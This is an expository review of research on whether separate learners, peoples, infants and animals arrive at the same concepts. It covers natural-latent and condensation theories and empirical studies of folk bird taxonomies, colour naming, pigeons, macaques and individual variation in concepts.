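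where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, ε_med is the error in mediation and ε_red the error in redundancy. For Carol's coin, the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. So somebody who knows the bias should be able to tell, with little uncertainty, which side came up more often. The bound is cautious, since a direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.

The majority isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. Two coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time will almost certainly both have a majority of heads, but their second batches will look very different. So a learner who thinks in terms of bias can recover the category "coins that mostly land heads", but one who has only that category can't recover the bias.

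Grouping observations into larger batches can make a variable a better natural latent. Suppose a bag is 90% black or 90% white, with equal probability, and you put each marble back after drawing it. One marble leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the type of bag, and ten leave about 0.003 bits. The type of bag is therefore a poor natural latent for two marbles but a very good one for two batches of ten. Wentworth and Lorell similarly get a much better error bound for 1,000 rolls of a biased die by treating them as two batches of 500 instead of 1,000 separate observations.

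They also expect natural latents wherever some features of a thing last much longer than others. For example, two photographs of an aquarium taken a week apart show the same fish in unrelated positions. You can tell from either photograph which fish live in the tank, and once you know that, the positions in one don't help you guess the positions in the other. Many everyday categories pick out lasting features like these, so the theorem is relevant beyond physics.

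### Dividing the observations

The learners must agree on how to divide what they observe into parts. This may seem a minor requirement, but it can decide which categories they end up with. Take the four insects that Ada and Ben sorted differently, the caterpillars and butterflies of the monarch and the cabbage white, and suppose that all four are equally common. The natural latent depends on which features go in which part:

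| First part | Second part | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| Has wings | Chews leaves, hatched on milkweed, carries toxins | Stage of life |
| Hatched on milkweed | Has wings, chews leaves, carries toxins | Species |
| Has wings, hatched on milkweed | Chews leaves, carries toxins | Stage and species together |
| Has wings, chews leaves | Hatched on milkweed, carries toxins | None worth having, since the parts are unrelated |

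If Ada divides the features as in the second row and Ben as in the first, she will find the species and he will find the stage of life. Both will have found exact natural latents, but the theorem won't apply because the latents are for different parts. Wentworth and Lorell usually have in mind parts that are separate in space or time, and learners may well agree on those more easily than on how to group features. But the theorem still requires them to agree, and a learner with a bat's senses might divide the world into different parts.

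Agreement on predictions is also an assumption. Blackwell and Dubins show one way learners could reach it, but only if they see the same things. Wentworth and Lorell assume slightly less, since Ada and Ben need to agree only about the two parts.

Some parts of the world have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the same quantity can be worked out from either part alone and accounts for everything that links the two. Stripes and hissing are linked, but nothing you can work out from the stripes alone is certain to match what you work out from the hiss. Ada therefore has no natural latent to find, and no choice of latent would guarantee that Ben's latent determines hers.

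Strict redundancy is also awkward for continuous quantities. For example, no finite number of tosses reveals a coin's exact bias. A looser definition requires only that each part give as much information about the latent as both parts together, but it leads to weaker guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever an approximate latent of the looser type exists, one of the strict type does too. In an update to the forum version of *Natural Latents*, they report that the proof had a fatal flaw and that the problem is still open.

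Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a translation exists. Ben's latent might be the position and speed of every molecule in one region of the gas. Those values determine the temperature, but Ben may never have calculated the temperature or had any use for it. Even if Ada and Ben both think in terms of temperature, they can separate "warm" from "hot" at different points. A shared latent gives two learners the same categories only if its values fall into separate groups, as with black and white bags, or if something else leads the learners to divide them at the same points.

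Wentworth and Lorell suggest that learners will tend to use natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information needed to explain the link between the parts, so it should suit a learner with limited capacity. It also contains all the information that either part can supply alone, so it should suit a learner who sometimes sees only one part. This is plausible, but they present it as an intuition and don't prove it. They also point to the speed with which babies learn words as a sign that people's concepts already match, though people also have similar brains and surroundings, which might explain the match.

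### Notebooks with tags

Natural latents deal with one latent at a time, but people have large systems of categories, some inside others. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) is about whole systems. Demski's (2025) review, also called *Condensation*, explains the idea with the example of an information desk. The clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little text as possible, whatever the visitor asks.

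Kirchner (2026) works through a small case in *Elementary Condensation*. A fair coin chooses a topic, either animals or tools. Three words are then chosen independently, each "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The topic contributes one bit of information, and the choice of each word within that topic contributes one more, for a total of four bits.

If you store each word separately, each takes two bits. To answer a question about the first two words, you then read four bits, although the words contain only three bits of information, because you read the topic twice. If you store the topic once, tagged for all three words, and one more bit for each word, you read exactly as many bits as the answer contains. If you tag the topic for only the second and third words, you have to store another copy for the first word, and some questions again require reading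 the topic twice. So a learner scores better by both finding the shared topic and recognising which observations it applies to.

Eisenstat calls a system a perfect condensation when every question can be answered with the minimum amount of information. Gillen and Chiang (2026) describe the requirements in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*. Each shared latent must be recoverable from any single observation it bears on, just as the topic can be recovered from any one word. The latents must also account for how the observations depend on one another.

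If two learners, Ada and Ben, both have perfect condensations of the same observations, their systems correspond. Any latent in Ada's system, together with the broader latents above it, determines the matching group of latents in Ben's system, and Ben's group determines Ada's. The broader latents are those that bear on the same observations and others. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between natural latents is a special case, in which one latent bears on every observation and the rest of the information belongs to single observations.

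Few systems will be perfect, so the approximate version of the result matters more. According to Eisenstat (2026), in *Research Directions in Condensation*, the latents of two systems should match one to one if the systems are nearly perfect, in a sense he defines, and their latents bear on sufficiently different sets of observations. Without that separation, the agreement is weaker, with each of Ada's latents determined by some small set of Ben's and vice versa. In a picture of a tree, for instance, the position of the whole tree and the shape of a branch separate cleanly only if the tree is much larger than the branch.

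Eisenstat's example of looser agreement is a random walk, in which someone steps left or right at random each second. Ada and Ben both summarise the walk by recording the position at a few moments and filling in the gaps, but they choose different moments. Their latents won't match one to one, but Eisenstat expects that either learner could estimate any of the other's recorded positions fairly well from a few of their own. He also says the theory needs more natural examples of near-perfect condensation than the ones he has, which involve adding up rolls of biased dice.

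Demski points out that some observations have no perfect condensation, or even a close approximation to one. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and writes on a card whether they match. Any two of these three results are independent, so they have no common information to put in a shared notebook. But any two also determine the third. If you store one bit for each result, answering a question about all three requires reading three bits, although they contain only two bits of information. Moving a bit into a shared notebook would mean reading more bits for some questions about fewer results.

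Demski also doubts that condensation is a good model of how minds work. It ignores how much computation an answer requires, and the rule that a clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag seems contrived, although the results depend on it. Kirchner used the score to compare ways of extracting concepts from language models, but did not test whether two systems with good scores agree.

In *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), Demski compares the assumptions of condensation with those of natural latents. Both theories are arguments that learners who agree about a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, will also share more abstract concepts. Condensation covers more concepts at once, but it requires both learners to organise their information well, whereas natural latents allow one of them to use any mediating latent.

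### Concepts that determine one another

Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the very pattern that defeats condensation, in which any missing part can be recovered from the others. Hu calls a set of parts with this property a determination, and treats concepts as parts of a learner's experience that fit together in this way. The definition uses the length of the shortest program that produces a string, so it doesn't need probabilities. A string *x*ᵢ belongs to a determination if

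*K*(*x*ᵢ | all the other parts) ≈ 0,

up to a term that grows only with the logarithm of the lengths involved.

This condition alone excludes very little. Hu notes that you can turn any collection of strings into a determination by adding a string that lists all the others. To tell natural divisions from unnatural ones, Hu therefore measures their excess information, roughly the number of extra bits needed to describe the parts separately instead of the whole. Suppose the two coins and the card become three lists of a million entries each. Describing the lists separately takes about three million bits, but two of them are enough to recover the third, so the excess is about a million bits.

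Hu's "dialectics" revises concepts by assigning each new piece of information to whichever competing concept gives the shortest description of it. Concepts can then grow, split or merge, as "morning star" and "evening star" did when astronomers decided they were one planet. This suits the history of science better than a fixed set of latents does. But no program can calculate the length of the shortest description in general, so real learners have to approximate it, and two learners with different approximations could assign the same evidence to different concepts.

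Hu also explains how one learner could pass a concept, such as that of an avocado, to another by giving a few examples or a short description. The receiver starts from these and rebuilds the concept by running the same revision process as the sender. The method relies on the two learners sharing this process and having overlapping experience. A receiver with a different process might build a different concept from the same examples or description.

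None of the four contributions Hu lists proves that two learners who never exchanged a seed will divide their experience in the same way. The theory fits a teacher and a pupil better than two peoples who have never met.

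## Do separate societies and other animals sort living things and colours as we do?

Researchers have mostly used living things and colours to study whether peoples with separate histories have the same categories. In any one forest, nearly every animal clearly belongs to one species, so people might agree about animals because they have noticed the same gaps between species. Hues shade into each other without gaps, so agreement about colours would need another explanation, such as similar eyes, similar needs or borrowed words.

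### Names for birds and plants

The biologist Ernst Mayr spent several months with hunters in the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea. They had 136 names for the 137 species of bird that ornithologists recognised there, and Mayr concluded that the hunters and the ornithologists had found the same divisions in nature. Jared Diamond reported a similar match among the Fore, another people of New Guinea. He attributed the match to the gaps between species that live in the same place. Species that blur into each other over thousands of miles, like the Arctic gulls, can still be distinct in any one place.

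Although the hunters had not learned about birds from museums, they and the ornithologists looked at the same birds with the same kind of eyes, and both had good reasons to look closely. Ludwig notes in *Revamping the Metaphysics of Ethnobiological Classification* that Mayr made many of his remarks on the subject only in passing, though they greatly influenced anthropologists.

The results for plants were messier. In 1966, Brent Berlin, Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven compared 200 plant names used by the Tzeltal Maya of southern Mexico with botanical species. Of these names, 34% matched a single species, 41% covered several, and 25% covered only part of one. The Tzeltal tended to divide plants they grew or used more finely than botanists did, and to lump together those they had no use for. Many of the exact matches were for introduced plants, and Berlin and his colleagues thought most of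 these matches reflected contact with Spanish-speaking culture. If so, the matches are weak evidence that people arrive at the same categories independently.

Seven years later, the same three researchers looked at essentially the same data and decided that folk and scientific categories agreed well. Boster, in *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology*, explains that they had changed what they counted. In 1966 they counted the smallest named categories, which would make English speakers' division of one species into sweet corn, popcorn and dent corn look like a mismatch. In 1973 they counted broader categories like "corn", which is one species. This seems a fair way to find where folk and scientific categories agree, but choosing the level with the best match will naturally give a better match than fixing the level in advance.

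### The level at which agreement is strongest

People usually sort living things into a hierarchy with a few ranks, such as plant, tree, oak and white oak. Atran (1998), in *Folk biology and the anthropology of science*, calls groups like oaks and robins "generic species", and argues that people everywhere have this rank and know most about it. The term combines the scientific ranks of genus and species because most people have little need to separate them. In any one place, a genus of large animals or trees usually has only one species, so the same name fits both.

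Classifications differ more at higher ranks. Botanists have no group that corresponds to "tree", since many plant families contain both trees and small herbs. Medin and Atran report in *The Native Mind* that the Itza' Maya of Guatemala have a word for birds that also includes bats. The Karam of New Guinea do not class the cassowary, a large flightless bird of great importance to them, as a bird.

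When people divide a generic species into smaller groups, local custom often matters more than biology. The Itza' distinguish red mahogany from white, although the red is apparently no redder than the white. They prefer the red's deeper grain, and Atran connects the names with an old Maya tradition that associated red with the rain-bringing east wind and white with the deceptive north wind.

Wilson and Kemp (2024), in *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification*, measured how closely folk categories of birds in three unrelated languages match scientific ones. They used two editions of a standard scientific checklist, the first based mainly on birds' appearance and behaviour, and the second also on genetic evidence.

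| Language | Place | Folk categories | Exact matches, 1974 checklist | Exact matches, 2023 checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anindilyakwa | Groote Eylandt, Australia | 77 | 55 (71%) | 55 (71%) |
| Tlingit | South-east Alaska | 86 | 76 (88%) | 74 (86%) |
| Zapotec | Oaxaca, Mexico | 68 | 51 (75%) | 52 (76%) |

A category counted as an exact match if a scientific group of any rank contained exactly the same local birds. The Anindilyakwa category *yukwurrijija* is not a match because it includes two kites, an eagle and a falcon but leaves out another falcon. The test is fairly easy to pass, since a name for just one local species matches automatically. But speakers of three languages on two continents still had to tell many similar species apart to do this well.

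Scientists and villagers might agree only because both are human. To examine this, Wilson and Kemp tried to predict which pairs of birds would have the same folk name. In all three languages, the best single predictor was how close the birds were in the 1974 checklist, which did better than the 2023 checklist or an evolutionary tree. So as biologists learned more about how birds are related, their classification moved slightly further from folk names. In two of the languages, the prediction improved when Wilson and Kemp added the birds' similarity on 11 body measurements, such as weight and beak length. A later preprint, also called *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification*, extends the study to seven languages and again finds that the traditional classification fits folk names better than the evolutionary one.

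So human eyesight explains only part of the match, because how birds look also depends on how they are related. Villagers have also sometimes recognised distinctions before scientists did. The Iban of Borneo had long distinguished two kinds of marang tree that Western botanists treated as one until a genetic study in 2022.

### Students who had never seen the birds

Boster and two colleagues asked the Awajún and Wambis, two Jívaro peoples of the Amazon, to name bird specimens. The villagers often disagreed about the names, but they tended to confuse birds that scientists classify as close relatives. They had had many generations to study their birds and agree on names, so Boster then wanted to know whether people without that history would group the birds in the same way.

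Boster then gave some of the specimens to American undergraduates who had no training in zoology and did not know South American birds. They sorted 15 songbirds and, separately, 15 birds from other orders, such as hawks, toucans and woodpeckers. The students, villagers and scientists agreed considerably. Language and instruction can't explain the students' agreement with the villagers, since the students had no names for these birds and nobody to copy, but both groups had human vision and looked at the same specimens.

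The groups agreed more about hawks and toucans than about songbirds, which diversified more recently and differ less clearly from one another. Boster had chosen the two sets so that their scientific family trees had the same shape, and similar people sorted both. The difference in agreement therefore came mainly from the birds, much as it came from the clusters in the rectangle experiment.

The anthropologist Roy D'Andrade wondered whether the groups had noticed different features and agreed only because those features go together. For example, one person might tell a gull from a jay and a cardinal by its feet, and another by its beak. To check, Boster and D'Andrade took 16 measurements of each bird's size and colours and worked out which best explained each group's sorting. All the groups relied on much the same features, and all switched to a different set for the songbirds. People seem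 to have looked for whatever features distinguished the birds in front of them, and to have found the same ones, instead of applying one fixed habit to every bird.

### Oaks and trees

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues looked for the level at which people most readily sort things, which they called the basic level. "Chair" is at this level, while "furniture" is above it and "kitchen chair" below. The basic level is the most general one at which the members of a category share many features, have similar shapes and are handled with similar movements. Adults prefer basic-level names, and children learn them first.

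Rosch expected the basic level for living things to be the rank of oaks and trout, as Berlin's work suggested. For American students it was trees and fish, most likely because they knew little about nature. Another study found that many American students knew the words "maple", "oak" and "elm" but could not identify any of these trees. Like Burge's patient with arthritis, they were using words that other people understood better.

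Medin and Atran describe a different test, of how far people extend a new fact. Researchers told Itza' elders, for instance, that all black vultures can catch a certain disease, and asked whether all other vultures could catch it, or all other birds. They asked American students similar questions about diseases, proteins and enzymes. Both groups often extended a fact from one kind of vulture to all vultures, but were much less willing to extend it to all birds. The main difference was that the students were rather more willing than the Itza' to extend facts to all birds.

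So the students named things at the level of "tree" but, like people who knew far more about plants, reasoned at the level of "oak". Medin and Atran think people everywhere expect members of a generic species to share a hidden nature. The students could also have picked up this expectation from English, where names like "red oak" and "white oak" suggest that oaks belong together. Medin and Atran found the same pattern with names that lack this clue, such as "poodle", though students could have learned in many other ways that dogs are alike inside.

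Expertise doesn't always make people's categories more alike, because experts have different jobs. In a study of American tree experts in the 1990s, Medin, Atran and two colleagues found that taxonomists and park maintenance workers sorted trees mostly by their physical features, though the two groups weighted those features differently. Landscapers sorted trees by how useful they were for planting. But when asked which trees would share a disease, the landscapers did not rely on those groupings. They had more than one classification and used the one that suited the question.

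### Pigeons and photographs

All the people in these studies have human brains and most of the same needs, so comparing them can't show how much those shared brains and needs matter. In the 1970s, Richard Herrnstein and his colleagues at Harvard trained pigeons to sort photographs. In one experiment, a pigeon earned food for pecking only when a slide showed a tree. The slides included many kinds of trees, in leaf or bare, near or far away. When shown new photographs, the trained pigeons still pecked mostly at those with trees. Other pigeons learned to pick out bodies of water, or one particular woman.

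The result depends on the new photographs, because a pigeon could do well on familiar slides by memorising them. Pigeons have excellent memories, and in a later experiment William Vaughan and Sharon Greene taught them an arbitrary division of 320 pictures. But a bird can't have memorised a slide it had never seen, so it must have responded to something the new tree pictures had in common with the old ones.

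In 1980, Herrnstein and Peter de Villiers repeated the experiment with underwater photographs, some of which included fish. Pigeons don't hunt fish, and it is hard to see how evolution could have given them a special ability to recognise fish under water. They still learned the category and applied it to new pictures. Other pigeons took longer to learn an arbitrary division of the same photographs. This difference is the best evidence in these experiments of a real match between pigeons and people, because it suggests that the pigeons already saw pictures of fish as fairly similar to one another.

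Pigeons and people have very little in common except a world with the same light and objects. Their last common ancestor lived about 300 million years ago, and pigeons have four types of colour-sensing cone cell where people have three. But in the tree experiments, the experimenters chose the category and rewarded the birds for using it. The results show that pigeons can learn our category of trees, but they don't show that pigeons would have formed it themselves. Shigeru Watanabe and two colleagues later trained pigeons to tell Monet's paintings from Picasso's, a distinction the birds presumably had no use for until they were rewarded with food for making it. These pigeons could also sort paintings they had not seen before.

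### Colour words around the world

Colours vary continuously, so if people name them alike, it can't be because colours come in separate groups. Soils also vary continuously, in texture and colour, and the K'ekchi Maya corn farmers Boster worked with sorted them mainly into "good earth" and "bad earth", according to whether corn would grow. Until the 1960s, most anthropologists thought each society divided colours just as freely.

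Berlin and Paul Kay suspected otherwise, because each had found the colour words of a foreign language fairly easy to learn. They sent their students around the San Francisco Bay area with colour charts to interview speakers of other languages. *Basic Color Terms* (1969), which covered 20 languages, reported that even speakers of the same language often disagreed about where one colour ended and the next began. Speakers agreed much more about the best example of each colour, and the best examples fell into 11 groups across all the languages. Languages with few colour words also tended to have the same ones. A language with three words had them for black, white and red. A fourth word was for yellow or green, and blue and brown came later.

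Apart from the Tzeltal speakers, who were in Mexico, the people interviewed lived in the Bay Area and most probably used English too, so much of the agreement might have come from contact with English. Kay, Berlin and others later began the World Color Survey, in which linguists showed 330 colour chips, one at a time, to about 25 speakers of each of about 110 languages. Most of these languages were spoken by small indigenous groups far from any large city, which largely removed the influence of English, though not of neighbouring languages.

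The survey confirmed that some ways of dividing colours are much more common than others, but the original sequence needed several revisions. Rosch had found that the two colour words of the Dani of New Guinea cover more than black and white. One covers white, red and yellow, and the other covers black, green and blue. Many languages have a single word for green and blue, and the Waorani of the Amazon group yellow with white.

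It is still unclear why the pattern exists. In 1978, Kay and Chad McDaniel attributed it to cells in the visual system, some of which respond in opposite ways to red and green and others to yellow and blue. Later measurements showed that the cells' preferred colours were closer to cherry and teal, and to chartreuse and violet, so they don't match the best examples of most colour words. In *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming*, Xiao, Kavanau and colleagues (2011) found a better match for a simpler division, between warm and cool colours. Colour words seldom cross this line, which depends on which of two types of cone cell a colour stimulates more than its background does.

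### Colour words that do their job

Terry Regier, Noga Zaslavsky and others have tried to explain colour words by what speakers need them for. When you name a colour, your listener has to guess which shade you mean. More colour words allow better guesses, but they also give speakers more to learn and remember.

Suppose six hues are spaced evenly around a circle and people talk about each equally often. If one word covers all six, the listener's best guess will be off by 1.5 steps on average. If there are two words and each covers three neighbouring hues, the listener can guess the middle one and be off by an average of 0.67 of a step. If the two words cover alternate hues instead, the average error of the best guess is 1.33 steps, even though the language still has two words. So speakers who want to be understood have a reason to give neighbouring hues the same name.

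But there are three equally good ways to divide the circle into two runs of neighbours. So efficiency can't explain why different languages put boundaries in similar places unless something else makes the hues unequal. In 2007, Regier, Kay and Naveen Khetarpal pointed to the uneven shape of human colour space, where people can see bigger differences in some regions than in others. They calculated which divisions would put the most similar colours together, and these resembled the systems of many real languages. When they shifted each language's boundaries around the hue circle, the shifted system did worse than the real one for most languages.

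Zaslavsky, Regier and two colleagues gave a more general version in 2018. In their theory, an efficient language makes the following quantity as small as possible:

*I*(*M*; *W*) − β *I*(*W*; *U*).

*M* is the colour as the speaker has it in mind, *W* is the word and *U* is the colour in the world. The first term is the information the speaker has to put into words, and the second is how much the listener learns from the word. β is the weight a language gives to accuracy over simplicity. When β is low, the best system has only a few broad categories. As β rises, they split into smaller ones, in an order rather like Berlin and Kay's. Most of the surveyed languages came close to the theoretical limit for some value of β.

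On this account, separate societies have similar colour words because they have similar eyes and a similar need to communicate, and their words differ partly because some societies need more precision. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* describes related simulations in which artificial speakers play naming games with one another, and connects the order in which the speakers' colour names appear with how finely people can tell hues apart in each part of the spectrum.

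The theory's map of similar colours comes from the judgements of people who already spoke a language. Zaslavsky and her colleagues also had to estimate how often people talk about each colour, partly from the naming data. The theory explains colour words well if we accept both estimates, but some of the pattern it explains may come from the estimates themselves.

### Boundaries that differ and boundaries that move

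Speakers of some languages divide colours in places where English speakers don't. The Berinmo of Papua New Guinea have five basic colour words. One of them, *nol*, covers green, blue and purple, while another, *wor*, covers yellow, orange and some colours that English speakers would call green. Debi Roberson, Ian Davies and Jules Davidoff showed people a colour, waited half a minute, and asked them to pick it out of a pair of similar colours. English speakers did better when one colour in the pair was blue and the other green. That didn't help the Berinmo, who did better when one was *nol* and the other *wor*. Human eyes alone can't explain this difference, since both groups have them.

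These differences are compatible with a strong general pattern, because a language can resemble others in most of its categories and still have its own boundaries. But they rule out the idea that people are born with the English set of categories.

A person's colour boundaries can also move within minutes. In *Swiping colors in virtual reality*, Aizenman, Goll and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to play a game in which they struck oncoming coloured cubes with either a blue sword or a green one, whichever matched the cube better. The researchers then replaced one of the seven hues to make the set slightly bluer or greener overall, and adjusted the swords accordingly. The players' boundary moved part of the way in the same direction. This happened even when all the hues were within a single colour category, so the shift was not specific to words like "blue" and "green".

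Pigeons did better in an older, similar experiment. They learned to match colours to three samples, and when the experimenters changed the samples, the birds still switched from one match to another at nearly the same hues. Pigeons may therefore have stable colour categories, though these need not be the same as ours. The two tasks also differed, since the people had to choose about once a second.

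### Infants who don't know the words

Infants a few months old have human eyes but don't yet know any colour words. In 1976, Marc Bornstein and two colleagues showed four-month-olds a light until they lost interest, then changed its wavelength. The infants looked longer at the new light when adults would call it a different colour than when an equal change in wavelength left the colour name the same.

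However, equal steps in wavelength don't look equally big, so the infants may just have noticed the larger change. In 2017, a team led by Alice Skelton and Anna Franklin reported a better test, with 179 infants aged four to six months and 14 hues from the chart used in the World Color Survey. The infants treated the hues as five groups, roughly red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Some of the boundaries matched how cells early in the visual system compare signals from different cones.

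Infants of this age have lived for months among people who choose the colours of their toys and clothes. That influence seems weak compared with language, but it means the results can't prove that the categories are innate. Hues that look evenly spaced to adults may also look unevenly spaced to infants, so the apparent groups could arise because infants can tell some hues apart better than others.

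### Four macaques and 64 colours

Macaques have almost the same colour vision as people but no language. If our colour categories came from vision alone, macaques should have them too. Earlier studies of monkeys had conflicting results. One found categories like those of human adults, but the researchers had accidentally made it easier to compare colours from different categories. Another found a boundary between blue and green in people but not in baboons.

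In *The origin of color categories*, Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested four male macaques with 64 colours around the hue circle. In each trial, a monkey saw a coloured disc for three-quarters of a second, waited a little less than a second, and then chose one of four discs by looking at it. One of the four always matched the first disc exactly, and the monkey got a drink only for choosing that one. The monkeys completed 209,456 trials.

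The experimenters looked at the monkeys' mistakes because, if a monkey has a colour category, its wrong choices should drift towards the centre of that category from both sides. At first the monkeys seemed to have two categories, one centred on peach and the other on teal. English speakers had shown four in similar tests.

But a badly spaced set of colours would cause the same drift. If the 64 colours are more alike around teal than the experimenters intended, a monkey will make more mistakes in that direction. To separate the explanations, Garside and colleagues compared mistakes between neighbouring colours. If teal is a real category, a monkey should often mistake a colour far from the category's centre for one nearer the centre, but seldom the other way round. If the spacing is at fault, the two mistakes should be equally common.

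Uneven spacing fitted the monkeys' mistakes best. It scored 197,402 on a measure of fit where lower is better, compared with 198,616 for real categories and 199,416 for neither. When the researchers reanalysed an earlier set of human data, real categories fitted best, scoring 76,191, compared with 76,577 for neither and 76,912 for uneven spacing. Garside and colleagues concluded that people share colour categories and macaques don't, and that language is a plausible reason for the difference.

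One monkey did seem to have its own colour category, centred on pea green. This suggests that a monkey can form a colour category without language and that the method can detect one. But this was only one animal, and even its data fitted the spacing explanation better overall.

Training might also have hidden categories the monkeys already had. Each monkey earned drinks for exact matches over tens of thousands of trials, and Aizenman and colleagues cite evidence that people's category effects often shrink or disappear with training. Garside and colleagues reply that the rewards did not remove the monkeys' other biases. They also gave people a version of the four-choice task online and found a pattern like the one in earlier human studies, but each person did too few trials for a detailed analysis.

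If macaques have no shared colour categories, similar eyes are not enough to produce them. Something else must then explain the infants' groups, perhaps a difference between human and monkey brains, or the same uneven spacing that distorted the first analysis of the monkeys. The division between warm and cool colours is especially puzzling, because Xiao and colleagues also found it in the responses of macaque visual cortex. It seems that an animal's brain can register a difference between colours that the animal doesn't use to sort them.

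### Brothers and sisters

Everyone has a body and relatives, but languages divide up both differently. In 32 of the 61 languages in *Shared structure of fundamental human experience revealed by polysemy network* (Liang, Xu and Ran, 2024), the word for "foot" can also mean the leg or the sole. Words for siblings vary much more.

Siblings come in eight kinds if we note the speaker's sex, the sibling's sex and which of them is older. English has one word for the four kinds of brother and another for the four kinds of sister. The Awajún, who grouped birds much as American students did, have three words. *Kai* is a woman's sister, *yatsu* is a man's brother, and *uma* is a man's sister or a woman's brother. The two languages match on whether both kinds share a word in 16 of the 28 possible pairs. The corrected Rand index is 0.09, so the match is hardly better than chance.

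Eight kinds of sibling can be sorted in 4,140 ways. In 1967, Sara Nerlove and Kimball Romney examined the sibling words of 245 societies and found only 12 systems that occurred regularly and a few rare ones. The English system, which seems obvious to its speakers, occurred in about a tenth of the societies. Nerlove and Romney explained the small number of systems partly by how people think. Hardly any society has a word that covers an arbitrary mixture, such as a man's older sister and a woman's younger brother.

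The facts of birth and sex are the same everywhere, but they don't favour one system. There is one kind of sibling for each combination of the three features, so there are no clusters to discover. Which features matter can then depend on custom. Systems that separate siblings of the speaker's own sex from those of the opposite sex, as the Awajún one does, are most common in societies where brothers and sisters are expected to avoid each other.

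## How far do individuals agree, and what does communication add?

Studies of colour words and sibling words compare whole languages and mostly treat the speakers of each language as though they agree. English speakers all call the same bird a penguin, but one may think of penguins mainly as birds and another mainly as sea animals.

### Is a penguin more like a chicken or a whale?

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to estimate how many versions of an ordinary concept exist among Americans. They recruited 1,799 people online. Half answered questions about ten animals and half about ten American politicians. Each person had one target, such as "penguin", and chose which of two others from the same set was more similar to it. The nine others make 36 pairs, and each pair came up twice so the researchers could check whether each person answered consistently.

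People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. Agreement between different people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across the words. Marti and colleagues take the average to mean that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree, but it is hard to interpret. When a question has only two answers, about half of all pairs of people in a large group will match even if the group splits evenly, so a measure that falls to 33% can't be a simple count of matching answers. The estimate of how many versions there are doesn't depend on this measure.

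### Counting versions of a concept

To count the versions, the researchers sorted people into groups whose members answered alike. A single group is simple but predicts the answers badly, while a separate group for each person fits every answer but explains nothing. To balance the two, their model starts with a preference for few groups. It adds people one at a time, and each newcomer either joins an existing group, with a probability that depends on the group's size, or starts a new one. The second person has a 1 in 2 chance of starting a new group, and the tenth 1 in 10. The model then weighs this preference against how well the groups fit the answers, allowing for as much inconsistency as people showed when they saw a question twice.

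With about 90 people for each word, the model found between 5 and 13 groups for the animals and between 9 and 19 for the politicians. To estimate how many more a larger sample would reveal, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method from ecology. If an ecologist nets 100 butterflies and finds several species only once, there are probably others she has missed. A basic version of the estimate is

*S* = *S*_obs + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂),

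where *S*_obs is the number of groups found among *n* people, *f*₁ is the number of groups with one member and *f*₂ the number with two. Suppose 100 people fall into ten groups, of which four have one member and two have two. The formula adds about four unseen groups, for a total of 14. Marti and colleagues used a refinement that also considers groups of three and four. Their estimates went as high as 50 for some words, and they conclude that at least ten to thirty versions exist even for common nouns.

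In a second experiment with a different task, another 1,000 people said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to two of the animals or two of the politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful. The model found 6 to 11 groups for the animals and 6 to 16 for the politicians, close to the results of the first experiment.

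Together, the two experiments are good evidence that people's concepts differ in stable ways, but weaker evidence that each concept has a definite number of versions. The model divides people into groups even if their ideas of a penguin vary gradually from one person to the next. Its starting assumptions also favour several groups. For 90 people, they imply about five groups on average and only a 1 in 90 chance of a single group, though 36 answers from each person should outweigh this. A more serious worry is that people may have remembered their first answers when the questions were repeated. They would then look more consistent than they were, and the model would classify some passing whims as different concepts.

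The experiments also measured similarity and features, not which things people apply a word to, so two people in different groups may always agree on which animals are penguins. The amount of variation depended heavily on the word. The chance that two people belonged to the same group ranged from 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians.

People were bad at judging how many others shared their view, so a person's feeling that everybody shares her idea of a penguin is poor evidence that they do. After each choice, people guessed how many out of 100 would agree with it. They typically guessed about two-thirds, whether the true number was close to zero or close to 80. Their guesses did rise when agreement was nearly universal, so they weren't ignoring the question.

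### Plants, jackets and chess

If natural kinds lead learners to the same categories, people should agree more about plants than about clothes or games. Durstewitz and Buehler looked for this advantage in the definitions they collected. They asked 125 people to complete sentences such as "A plant is..." in 100 to 150 characters, for three words in each of three domains. They then calculated how alike two people's definitions of each word were on average, a measure they call sharedness:

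| | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | plant 0.787 | flower 0.814 | rose 0.846 |
| Made by people | clothing 0.809 | jacket 0.847 | blazer 0.833 |
| Social | game 0.789 | board game 0.815 | chess 0.822 |

The natural words had no advantage, averaging 0.816, between the words for clothes at 0.830 and those for games at 0.809. The broadest word in each row had the lowest score, perhaps because people defining "plant" can be thinking of anything from moss to oaks.

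These scores look high, but the scale runs from 0 to 1 in a misleading way. Sharedness is

*S* = (1 + average cosine) / 2,

where the cosine is 1 if the language model places two definitions in the same direction and 0 if it places them at right angles, as it might two unrelated sentences. Unrelated definitions therefore score about 0.5, not 0. On the same scale, a definition of a rose and a definition of a jacket score 0.665 on average, and a definition of a rose and one of a flower score 0.798. So two people's definitions of a plant were slightly less alike than one person's rose and another's flower.

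This is a weak test of natural kinds because each cell of the table had only one word. "Jacket" may have scored well because jackets are easy to describe, not because people make them. The method could also understate agreement about natural kinds. If roses share many properties, people have more true things to choose from when they define one. Two gardeners could agree about every rose in the garden, yet one might mention thorns and the other scent. The volunteers were also mostly young, and about four-fifths were not native English speakers, so some of the variation may come from their English rather than their concepts.

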